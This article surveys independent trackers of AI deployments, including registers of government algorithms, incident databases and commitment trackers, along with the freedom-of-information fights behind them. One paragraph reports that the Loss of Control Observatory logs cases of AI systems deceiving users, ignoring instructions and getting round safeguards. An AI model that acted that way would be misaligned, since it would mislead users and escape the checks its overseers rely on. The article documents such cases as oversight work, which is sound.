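# Independent Civil Society Tracking of AI Deployments

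## What independent AI inventories are and who keeps them

In independent civil society tracking of AI, charities, university researchers and campaign groups compile public lists of the AI systems that governments and companies use, the harm those systems do, and the safety promises that developers make. A deployment here means an organisation's use of an AI system for a real task, including use inside the company that built it. Many of the lists cover automated decision-making systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or informs the officials who make them. The oldest of the main lists go back only to about 2019.

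### A suspended benefit claim

In January 2022 the British MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about a constituent whom she called Maria. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had suspended Maria's Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. She lost her home in Liverpool and moved to Osamor's constituency in London. The debate concerned 29 constituents in the same position, all Bulgarian nationals (Parallel Parliament, 2022). One had gone 11 months without payment. The department told Osamor's office little more than that a Risk Review Team had the cases.

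That team took on claims that another unit, the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, had identified as a high fraud risk. The department had suspended 174,000 claims under this process by February 2022, according to Stevens's *Risky business*, an article in the Child Poverty Action Group's bulletin. By March the intelligence service had more than 600 rules for matching data. The department would not explain how it chose claims for review. The minister David Rutley called the methods "sensitive" in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2021) and argued that publishing them would weaken the department against fraud. So nobody outside the department could tell whether software, an official or a mix of both had picked out Maria.

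A watchdog's list would have given her lawyer a starting point. None existed for British government systems at the time; the charity Public Law Project opened one a year later. *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making in Public Bodies* (Baldwin, Hooper and Alegre, 2024), a set of training slides for housing lawyers, reproduces that list's entries on benefits. They include a "Common Risk Engine" that gives a risk score to Universal Credit claims referred to the counter-fraud directorate, a matching service that looks for undisclosed income or capital, and a machine-learning pilot in which the DWP itself had noted some bias. The slides also set out the remedies, including the Equality Act, data protection complaints and judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A lawyer who knows a tool's name and purpose can ask for its impact assessment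 and tell a judge which process the claim is about.

Without a list of AI deployments, each lawyer has to start from scratch. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes an investigation that Foxglove, a legal campaign group, began in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. After three years, the two groups could report the outline of the system, in which an algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and human agents then review the cases.

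Even fairly limited evidence can support a legal argument. In a letter threatening judicial review, Public Law Project (2024) described the DWP's use of automation by drawing on public reports, a parliamentary debate, ministers' written answers and replies to freedom of information requests (legal demands that a public body release records it holds, subject to exemptions). It argued that the department was ignoring its own guidance, which calls for individual consideration before a suspension. It also alleged that the department was hiding criteria that affect people's entitlements, delegating to software what statute gives to officials, and breaching data protection law. Much of this rests on inference, and the letter often uses "appears" and "seems". The department maintains that a human always takes the final decision to refuse a payment. Better records would have resolved some of these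 questions before the threat of legal action.

### Three kinds of tracker

An independent inventory is a list of AI deployments whose keeper neither runs the systems nor answers to those who do. Public Law Project's list is one example. Each record describes one system, usually with its name, the body that uses it and what it does. An official register can have the same columns, but its publisher is the government whose departments use the systems. In Britain, those departments write their own records to a common standard, and the government publishes them on a page called *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*.

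Who publishes a register affects what it contains. A government department knows things about its software that no outsider can find out, but it has little reason to publicise its own secrecy. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, surveyed 79 registers of public-sector algorithms around the world. Public bodies had published 68 of them, and universities, civil society groups or private organisations had published the other 11. The only two that rated each system's transparency were the independent British and Canadian registers, both named Tracking Automated Government (TAG). In August 2024, 38 of the 55 tools on the British register were rated low for transparency and one was rated high, Mach reported on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers.

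Incident databases collect events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against instructions, so one system can have many entries, while a system that has never visibly gone wrong has none. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. An official register of police technology would list such readers from the day the force began using them, whereas an incident database includes them when somebody reports what an officer did with them.

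A commitment tracker records what AI companies have promised on safety and compares it with what they did. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that by 10 February 2025 they would adopt policies for evaluating the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge, according to a press release on EIN Presswire (2025). Official registers of government AI use don't cover such failures, since a company can break a promise about evaluation without any government department using its products. Commitment trackers also require more judgement than inventories do, because whether a vague policy satisfies a vague pledge is more open to argument than whether a police force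 owns a drone.

### Who runs the main trackers, and who pays

Public Law Project launched the British TAG register in February 2023 with 41 tools, at a time when the government's own register explained six. The charity also takes public bodies to court, and the register reflects that work by flagging missing impact assessments and risks of discrimination, which a claimant's lawyer would look for. The charity's legal director, Ariane Adam, justified the register on the grounds that people cannot challenge an unlawful process if they do not know that the system behind it exists (Public Law Project, 2023).

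The Canadian TAG register followed in April 2024. Joanna Redden and four colleagues at the Starling Centre, a research group at Western University in Ontario, built it and found AI in nearly 300 federal projects. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) gives examples from predicting the outcome of tax cases to sorting applications for temporary visas.

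In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group funded mainly by donations, runs the Atlas of Surveillance with journalism students at the University of Nevada, Reno. The Atlas maps which police agencies use which surveillance technologies, including some that are clearly AI, such as face recognition, and some that don't necessarily use AI, such as body-worn cameras. By late 2022 it held 10,000 data points on about 5,500 agencies, with much of the data compiled by students and volunteers.

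The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that exists to run it. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the American safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including several of the engineers. Sean McGregor launched the database and is its executive director, and the institute also lists him as a director. The database also depends heavily on one editor, Daniel Atherton, whom it credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor.

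The Midas Project follows the practices of leading AI companies through Watchtower, its monitoring arm. Donors fund the group, which refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. This policy protects it from pressure from funders in those industries. But the group also campaigns, and it began by pressing Cognition, a start-up that makes autonomous coding agents, to publish a safety policy. A campaign group has an interest in finding broken promises, so careful readers will want to see the evidence behind each verdict.

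The Loss of Control Observatory, the youngest of the group, collects cases from posts on X of AI systems deceiving users, ignoring instructions or getting round safeguards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it, and the British government's AI Security Institute paid for the prototype (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, *Scheming in the wild*, 2026). The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Government funding makes "independent" a slightly awkward description, and it would look worse if the Observatory began to log failures in the government's own systems. But the Observatory is independent of the companies whose models it tracks, which matters most for this purpose.

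### Where the idea came from

Official and independent lists appeared at about the same time. In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first municipal AI registers, built on the same commercial platform, so that residents could look up what each system was for, what data it used and how people supervised it. That December, an American executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses.

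The Atlas of Surveillance was already under way. Its pilot in 2019 gathered 250 data points from counties along the Mexican border, and the national site opened in the summer of 2020. EFF started it because reporters, activists and local policymakers kept calling to ask what equipment their police had, and there was no official register to consult. The British TAG register, by contrast, began as a complaint that the official register was far too small. France has had a citizens' observatory of public algorithms since 2024, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Registers Of Government Ai* lists alongside the municipal registers.

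American authorities have long kept records of air and road accidents so that engineers can learn from them, and the AI Incident Database was created to do the same for software.

### From a fact to changed conduct

A published list works as oversight only if it leads an organisation to change what it does. Someone has to find a fact about the organisation, the list's keeper has to record it where others can look it up, and a reader has to notice it. Then a court, a legislature, a regulator or a buyer who can take its money elsewhere has to use that fact to put pressure on the organisation.

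Trackers can fail to find a case because the operator refuses to talk, as Rutley did. They can also miss one because no user reports it. Eastern Eye (2026) notes that the Observatory can log an incident only after a user notices the behaviour, sees that it matters and posts about it in public.

Recording fails when a known fact never gets into a public list, or drops out of one. In 2025 the DWP refused a request for information about AI tools that it intended to publish on the official register. It relied on an exemption for material due for later publication, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the freedom of information law, found in its *Decision notice* (2025) that the exemption did not apply. In Colombia, a government dashboard went offline in May 2023 because nobody renewed the software licence, according to Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena.

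A claimant who struggles with English is unlikely to search a database of algorithms, so her adviser has to know that it exists. Training sessions like the one Baldwin and colleagues gave therefore matter more here than the design of the website.

Maria's case reached an MP, who could raise it publicly but could not compel an answer. Osamor wrote to the minister in November 2021 and received a reply two months later, the evening before the debate. A court can do more. In 2018 a coalition of Dutch civil society organisations challenged SyRI, a system that linked data from many government agencies to flag people for fraud investigation. The District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges never learned what the risk model or its indicators were, and they held that this secrecy made the violation more serious. The ruling suggests that a claimant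 who can prove little more than a system's existence may still win, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps a list of such systems.

Even then, governments may not change their conduct much. The Dutch government did not appeal the judgment, but it then proposed new legislation on automated decision-making. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee urged the DWP to consider how its fraud models affect legitimate claims. The department resisted publishing specific measures, saying that fraudsters could exploit them. The committee replied, rightly it seems, that the number of people whose payments were delayed reveals nothing about how a model works.

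Every link has to hold, so the losses multiply. If each of the five links held four times out of five, independently of the rest, only about a third of facts would reach the end (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). These numbers are invented, but they show why doubling the length of a list may achieve little if nobody with power reads it. A list can also have an effect without the chain if an official who expects a system to appear on it drops or repairs the system beforehand, but an outsider would have great trouble showing that this had happened.

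### Accuracy and coverage

Two measures describe how good the list itself is. Accuracy is the share of its entries that are true and up to date. Coverage is the share of all real systems or events that it lists. They have the same numerator and different denominators:

accuracy = correct entries ÷ all entries on the list

coverage = correct entries ÷ all real systems or events

(This assumes one entry per system or event, with no duplicates among the correct ones.)

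A hypothetical government runs 100 automated systems. A cautious charity lists 20, each backed by a document, and 19 of the entries are right; the government has since scrapped the other system. The charity's list is 95% accurate and covers 19% of the systems in use. A second group works from news stories and suppliers' advertising and lists 150. Ninety of its entries are right, and the other 60 are duplicates, abandoned pilots and mistakes. Its list is 60% accurate and covers 90% of the systems.

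Which list is better depends on the user. A lawyer who finds a tool on the charity's list can probably rely on the entry, but an empty search tells her very little because the list omits four in five systems. An empty search of the second list is fairly good evidence that no such system exists, but she needs to check any entry she finds there before using it in court. Both lists would mislead someone who wants to know how far automation has spread through government, since the first count is too low by a factor of five and the second is too high by half.

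Accuracy is also easier for an outsider to measure than coverage. Anyone with patience can test accuracy by checking a sample of entries against documents. Measuring coverage requires knowing how many systems actually exist. That number was given for the imaginary government, but in a real government even the ministers often don't know it.

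## How watchdogs find out which systems governments use

Watchdogs have no complete list of the systems governments use, so they start from fragments, such as a sentence in a department's accounts or a line on an invoice. They then look for a document that names the system and explains what it does. Finding a fragment may take an afternoon, but getting the document can take years, and the government often withholds the most informative pages.

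### Hints in official papers and the press

Departments tend to mention their software in documents about something else. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 information requests about fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions. People had made them since 2018 through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that forwards requests to public bodies and publishes the replies. The department's annual report and accounts prompted more of these requests than any other type of document. In the 2021–22 edition, the department first disclosed a model that predicts which applications for an advance on Universal Credit are likely to be fraudulent, and the first questions about it arrived in July 2022.

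A watchdog can get answers from Parliament for free if it finds a member willing to ask the question, but the answers are often totals. A minister told the House of Commons that the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations, that 38 were still active and that together they had handled 44.46 million claims, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. A watchdog can use such totals to check how complete its own list is, but it can't build a register from them because they don't name the systems.

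Papers tabled in Canada's Parliament have disclosed specific AI projects. One from January 2023 said that the border agency was developing an algorithm to detect guns in X-rays of mail. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* (2024) reports that the agency later declined to tell a reporter what had become of the project, on the grounds that disclosing details of its targeting could make it ineffective. Such papers describe a project only at one point in time, so watchdogs have to find out separately what happened next.

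Other hints take practice to recognise. Mia Leslie of Public Law Project advises lawyers to read staff guidance and inspectors' reports for phrases such as "decision support", or for cases described as "flagged" with no explanation of who or what flagged them. A department that decides more cases than its staff could plausibly read may also be using software. These signs are weak by themselves, since an office with simple cases would also work quickly, but lawyers can use them to decide what to ask.

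Reporters can sometimes get answers from a press office when researchers can't. The same Canadian story established that the Department of National Defence had ended an AI hiring programme in March 2021, and that the Public Health Agency had dropped a project that looked for warning signs of suicide on social media. Press coverage is patchy, though. EFF's *Methodology*, which explains how the Atlas of Surveillance collects its data, warns that journalists sometimes misread what they find, and that police may abandon a technology without any reporter writing about it.

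### Purchase records and volunteers

Public bodies buy much of their software, so purchasing records can reveal which systems they use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) draws many of its leads from GovSpend, a database of American government procurement. A web tool called Report Back then assigns each volunteer or student one place and one technology, such as the Tulsa police department and body-worn cameras. The participant spends 20 to 30 minutes searching online for news stories, press releases, meeting minutes and other documents, and logs the result. EFF staff and several interns from the University of Nevada, Reno, check each entry. More than 1,300 people had contributed by February 2025.

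The two halves of this method need each other. A purchase record is good evidence that money changed hands and poor evidence that officers use the product, so someone has to look for signs of use. That work needs patience more than expertise, and volunteers can supply it in quantity. At 25 minutes each, the 10,000 data points that the Atlas held in late 2022 would represent about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. (This is only a rough guide. EFF imported some of the data ready-made, which saved time, while searches that found nothing added to it.)

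EFF's imported data came from lists that others had compiled. It includes federal grants for body-worn cameras, a map that the doorbell company Ring published of its partnerships with police, and a journalist's list of agencies with devices that imitate mobile phone masts. The California State Auditor surveyed every law enforcement agency in the state about licence-plate readers in 2019 and 2020, and EFF obtained the raw answers through a public records request. For licence-plate readers in California, that survey is probably better than anything volunteers could assemble, because an auditor can put the same question to every agency.

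A half-hour online search can find only information that someone has already posted, so EFF warns readers not to treat the Atlas as an inventory of every technology in use. EFF found face recognition especially hard to document because local governments kept suspending or banning it at short notice.

Purchase records have a different gap, in that they can miss systems built by a government's own staff. A tender notice shows that Kainos Software built the DWP's Common Risk Engine for £3.3 million. Currie and Spring could learn this from the notice even though the department had redacted its own documents so heavily that they couldn't tell how the engine related to the model for advances. The department's own staff built the advances model, so there was no contract to build it.

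### Information requests and the British register

Public Law Project's TAG register depends mainly on freedom of information requests. The register grew from 41 tools to 55 by October 2023, and Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* still gives 55 for 2025. In August 2024 the charity calculated that it had uncovered or more fully understood 46 of the 55 tools (83.6%) only through such requests, figures that Stuart posted on the rightsnet forum in *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*. The percentage combines tools that nobody outside government had heard of with tools that the charity already knew about in outline, so it can't be used to work out how many would otherwise have stayed hidden.

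An entry names the tool and its user, and describes how the tool works, which factors it relies on and what outsiders know about its unequal effects. It also rates the tool's transparency as low, medium or high, based on how much the public can find out. The rating does not measure whether the tool is accurate, fair or lawful, so a biased tool with thorough public documentation could receive a high rating.

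In August 2024, 38 tools rated low, 16 medium and one high. The low-rated tools included four DWP pilots for detecting fraud and error related to housing costs, undeclared partners, capital and self-employed earnings. These pilots rated low even though the department had released impact assessments for all four by March 2024, with heavy redactions, after a complaint to the ICO.

Requesters want impact assessments more than any other document. In a data protection impact assessment, an organisation describes what it will do with people's data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. An equality impact assessment covers the effect on groups that discrimination law protects. Together, they can confirm that a tool exists, show where in the process it is used and record the department's own concerns. British law doesn't generally require organisations to publish them. Only 27 of the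 tools on the register (49.1%) had an equality assessment that the public could read.

A UK freedom of information request is free, and the public body should reply within 20 working days. Of the 51 requests in Currie and Spring's sample, the Department for Work and Pensions answered 7 in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it held nothing relevant to the other 4. The replies yielded 44 internal documents, including data-sharing agreements with the Land Registry and the Student Loans Company. In the early years, requests for a named document were more successful than general questions about how the department used AI.

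Persistence also mattered. Four requests produced documents only after the sender complained to the ICO, while people who asked for the same papers and accepted a refusal did not get them. The department also seemed to follow no clear principle in deciding what to release. In 2024 it refused two requests for fairness or equality assessments of its advances model, then gave its fairness analysis to a third person that August. The analysis found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The sample includes only requests sent through one website, so it may not reflect how the department treats charities that write to it directly.

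A central government department can also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the regulations convert into 24 hours of work. In October 2024 a claimant named Lotz asked the DWP how it decided when to move each person from older benefits to Universal Credit. The department pointed him to published pages, and the ICO later accepted that the department held nothing more than it had already given him. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, questioned the department itself and learned that three teams held relevant records, including the code that produced the lists of claimants. The DWP had already spent 26.5 hours establishing what it had, and it estimated that extracting the code would take another 70. Lotz won his appeal in that the tribunal agreed the records existed, but he did not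 receive any of them.

### One tool from first hint to published record

In March 2015 the Home Office introduced an automated system for detecting sham marriages, in which couples marry to get round immigration law. Since April 2019 the department has used a machine-learning version trained on past referrals. Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office if either partner is subject to immigration control. The tool then rates the couple green or red, and a red rating leads to an investigation.

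Public Law Project sent its request on 27 November 2020. It asked whether the Home Office unit "still" used a triage model, so it evidently already had some hint of one. It also asked whether the model used nationality, and requested any impact assessments and staff guidance. It asked officials to black out exempt passages instead of cutting them, which lets a reader see how much is missing.

The Home Office replied on 17 December, confirming that the model existed and releasing an equality impact assessment with parts blacked out. On 3 February 2021, about ten weeks after the request, the charity made what it had learned public in *'Sham marriages' and algorithmic decision-making in the Home Office* (2021) and asked affected couples to get in touch.

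The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) added detail in April. The assessment listed eight criteria, all redacted. A graph in the same document showed that the tool failed between 20% and 25% of couples in which one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian. According to later evidence, the rate for couples with an Indian or Pakistani partner was between 10% and 15%. The Bureau understood the redacted text to mean that the process used nationality but did not rely on it alone, whereas two academics who later gave evidence for the charity read it as excluding nationality from the criteria.

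The charity spent three more years trying to get the eight criteria. It asked for an internal review in January 2021 and, after several reminders, was refused in June. It complained to the ICO in September 2021, and the ICO sided with the Home Office in July 2022. During the charity's appeal, the Home Office released two criteria, the number of journeys the couple had made together and the difference in their ages. This brought the known criteria to three, including registrars' observations of unusual behaviour. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 1 February 2023 in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The Upper Tribunal rejected a further appeal on all grounds on 28 February 2024 in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024).

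The charity lost partly because of how the original request was worded. It wanted the figures behind the nationality graph, and the tribunal accepted that the Home Office probably had them. But the request had asked for "copies of any equality impact assessments", which in the tribunal's view did not include working papers. Anyone who wanted the working papers would have to send a new request.

The tool still entered the public trackers. Eight days after the 2023 ruling, Public Law Project opened the TAG register, which gathers its findings on such systems. The AI Incident Database lists Public Law Project's 2021 article as a report under Incident 336, which concerns the tool's disproportionate flagging of certain nationalities.

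### The case for secrecy

Governments mostly argue that people would game a tool if they knew how it worked. The Home Office says organisers of sham marriages would coach couples to avoid what its criteria detect. The DWP told one requester that its assessments describe its data, techniques and controls, and that a fraudster could use the assessments to work out where the department looks. Under British law, this argument succeeds only if disclosure is likely to harm crime prevention, with a real and significant risk, and the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in openness.

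Public Law Project replied that officials should assess the risk for each criterion separately, since nobody can game a fixed trait such as nationality. The Home Office had already released three criteria, not all of them based on fixed traits, and had not suggested that this did any damage. The charity wanted only the list of criteria, without the weight the model gives each one. A couple who knew the list but not the weights could not be confident that changing one answer would change their rating from red to green.

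The tribunal was satisfied that people who knew the hidden criteria could adapt their behaviour or answers. That finding deserves some respect because the tribunal had read the criteria in private, which the charity could not do. The tribunal also held that the Home Office was best placed to judge the harm, which makes a department's claim hard to contest. Its treatment of bias is less persuasive. It accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", but doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand it, because registrars' referrals might be biased as well. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the charity, had explained that an outsider could compare each criterion with population data to see which ones track nationality, and then ask whether a fairer substitute exists. That comparison could still be useful even if the referrals were also biased.

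A different tribunal panel was more sceptical of officials but reached the same result. In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the DWP for impact assessments of its use of machine learning against fraud. The department refused, then released redacted versions in February 2023, after an ICO caseworker visited to discuss what it could reasonably withhold. The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) upheld the redactions and criticised only the delay. Hurfurt appealed, but the tribunal did not rule until March 2026, partly because the judge had been ill.

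In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the panel gave little weight to the DWP's own opinion of the danger. The department had described two gangs of benefit fraudsters, one of which took £53.9 million. The panel noted that both had used stolen identities or fake documents, and that nothing suggested either knew how the department processed data. It also thought that much of the material in the assessments did not belong there, and that they confused risks to claimants' data with risks to the department's systems. The panel still dismissed the appeal. It considered it unrealistic to separate the extraneous material from the rest, so the badly written assessments had in effect made disclosure harder.

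Security is sometimes a stronger reason than commercial interests for withholding information. Hurfurt himself accepted that the DWP could withhold details relevant to cyber-attacks. The department has also cited national security in refusing requests about its data analytics, and commercial interests in refusing requests about its advances model. The commercial reason is odd because the department's own staff built the model, although disclosure might have harmed companies that supplied data or computing.

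Both tribunals also took seriously the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information that are harmless separately become dangerous when combined. This is a problem for people who compile registers, because their work consists of combining such pieces. Currie and Spring call their own approach a "good faith mosaic". But anything released to one requester is in effect released to everyone, so the law can't easily treat them differently from a fraudster who would combine the same information.

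Requesters do better when they ask for less. In September 2025, the ICO rejected the DWP's reason for withholding its list of AI tools awaiting publication and gave the department 30 days to release the names. It pointed out that the requester had not asked for the full records, that some of the tools were already in use, and that the department had set no date for finishing. An earlier ICO notice, *Department for Work and Pensions* (August 2023), ordered the department to reply again because it had not considered everything a requester asked for about its fraud intelligence service.

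These are only a handful of cases, but in them outsiders tended to find out whether a tool exists and not how it chooses people. That is tolerable for someone compiling an inventory, who mainly needs the tool's name, owner and purpose, but much worse for anyone who wants to know whether the tool discriminates.

### Requests by individuals, and the courts

The tribunal in the sham-marriage case suggested that people could also make requests under data protection law, which entitles them to a copy of the information an organisation holds about them and to an explanation of the logic behind some automated decisions. Leslie recommends such requests because a full reply can show whether a tool played any part in a client's case. The person affected has to consent, and the reply covers only that person, so it might confirm that a tool exists but would reveal little about how it treats everyone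 else.

This route also assumes that people know when to ask. Schwarzmann (2024), an immigration lawyer, writes in *The Computer Says So* that Home Office policies increasingly mention automated tools, yet the department has never notified any of her clients that it used them. Her clients are among the people most likely to encounter such systems. The tribunal's suggestion also has a legal difficulty, because the right to an explanation is clearest where software makes the decision alone, and the same judgment stressed that officials investigate a couple before anything happens to them. The Home Office might therefore tell a couple who followed the suggestion that the right didn't apply.

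Litigation puts more pressure on a department, because a judge can ask follow-up questions. Lotz learned only through a list sent by the tribunal that the DWP held records. Public Law Project got two more criteria because the Home Office reconsidered its redactions while preparing for a hearing. In Hurfurt's case, the DWP's former head of advanced analytics gave evidence in person.

Documents disclosed to a court may still be kept from the public. The panel in Hurfurt's case heard part of it in private, gave him a summary, and directed that the tribunal's copies of the secret papers be destroyed 35 days after the decision unless someone applied to keep them. In the Dutch SyRI case, even the judges never saw the risk model. Lawyers are also expensive. Public Law Project had a barrister and two professors as witnesses, while Hurfurt and Lotz represented themselves.

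A watchdog that loses a disclosure case can still use what the tribunal said. On 17 February 2023, about two weeks after the tribunal refused to release the criteria, Public Law Project announced a legal challenge to the sham-marriage tool itself. The charity's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* quotes the tribunal's remark about indirect discrimination. Its letter to the Home Office alleged discrimination and breaches of data protection rules, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Public Law Project announces legal challenge against Home Office algorithm*.

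### The Canadian register

Joanna Redden's Canadian register draws on news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies. Redden took two years to compile it, with some help.

That is more than five times as many tools as the British register, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Public Law Project focuses on tools that make or inform decisions about people. Redden also lists a system that tracks invasive plants and insects, and a voice assistant that the navy tested for relaying commands on ships. Her approach gives a better picture of how far AI has spread through government, but many of the entries would be irrelevant to a claimant's lawyer.

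The entries are also less detailed than Redden would like. Her sources often don't show when or why an agency introduced a system, whether it still runs, what data it uses or whether anything has gone wrong. "It's very difficult for those on the outside to do this kind of work," she told The Canadian Press. A reporter filled some of the gaps by calling the departments. The immigration department confirmed that two 2018 pilots for sorting visa applications had become permanent, and said its automated systems can't reject an application or recommend a rejection. Global Affairs Canada, which had experimented with AI-written briefing notes, didn't respond.

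Redden's mix of sources partly makes up for the weaknesses of each. A parliamentary paper may name a pilot that no newspaper noticed, and an access request may produce a document about a tool that the government never mentioned to Parliament. All three sources still work only if an official wrote something down and somebody released it.

### Where information law is weak

Public Law Project lost its case but still obtained a redacted assessment, three criteria and a tribunal's view on discrimination. It had a statute with deadlines, a regulator that could inspect the hidden text, and two levels of appeal. Many watchdogs have much less to work with. In September 2026, Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group based in Latin America, published a guide for them, *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, by Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini. The guide reports that broad exceptions in access and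 data protection laws make it easy for governments to deny information of public interest. Where supervisory authorities exist at all, they often lack the mandate, money or skills to monitor how the state uses AI.

In a country like that, the sham-marriage request could have ended with the Home Office's first refusal in June 2021, and the two criteria that emerged during the appeal would have stayed hidden. A watchdog there would have to rely on purchase records, the press and people who suspect that a machine has judged them. Purchase records may not help much. The guide reviews 27 projects that document government AI, most of them in North America, Western Europe and Latin America, and finds that they record suppliers and contracts less consistently than the names of systems and agencies.

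Even a strong law does not guarantee disclosure. Australian agencies have a legal duty to inform the public about automated decisions. The country's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to use such systems and found that only 17% disclosed using them, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. For 74%, public information did not show whether they used automated decision-making. Some of these agencies may not use it, but outsiders cannot tell which.

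Nayyar and colleagues designed their tool for such conditions. It contains 50 questions about each system, from who supplied it to how a person can challenge its decisions, including 32 core questions for users who can't answer them all. Users give a definite answer only if a document refers to that specific system. Otherwise they choose "Unclear" and note what they know and what they are assuming. They keep the official account of a system separate from what independent observers report, and use a final field to list any information that remains unavailable.

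Recording gaps in this way lets campaigners count refusals and compare them between ministries, but it does little for someone whose benefits have stopped. "Unclear" in the audit column could mean that nobody has ever checked the system, or that somebody has and the ministry hasn't released the results.

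## How watchdogs track what companies deploy and promise

Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies. Nobody has a general right to be told by a bank whether software screens its job applicants, or by an AI developer which safety tests it ran before a release. Companies can ignore such questions, and many do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents' developers had four weeks to correct the draft entries, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

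Watchdogs rely on sources that each show only part of what a company does, usually a part the company has had some say in choosing. Some laws require companies to publish certain documents. Public bodies keep records of what they buy, and court filings contain allegations. Anyone can test a product that is on sale, or save a company's policies and compare each version with the last.

### New York City's hiring law

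In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to choose between candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, post the results on its website, and tell candidates about the software. The city does not collect the audits centrally, so anyone who wants to count them has to check employers' websites one by one.

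For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for posted audits and notices to candidates. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops and warehouses.

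The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and an outsider can't see how a hiring manager weighs a score.

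If the students found nothing on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld the result, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Employers may also send the notice to candidates by email or post, and the students would not have received it because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

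The 14 audits among 267 employers are therefore consistent with very different compliance rates. Every covered employer complied if only those 14 used a tool that the law covers, but only about one in ten did if half of the 267 used one. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, but the replies did not settle the question. It got 26, of which 23 said that the law didn't apply. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The count can also overstate compliance, since one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

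The published audits are probably not typical either. They report impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. But in a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer in New York took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A bad result is useful evidence in a lawsuit against the employer, while the fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day and applies only if the city discovers the violation.

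A crowd-sourced tracker found 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which later removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. More audits had become public, but neither figure helps determine how many there should be.

A regulator could answer that question by asking employers how they use their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of the law in its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's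 AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The regulator thus used outsiders' lists to decide where to look, which is encouraging for those who compile them. But it also meant that the city examined companies that had published something and overlooked employers that had posted nothing.

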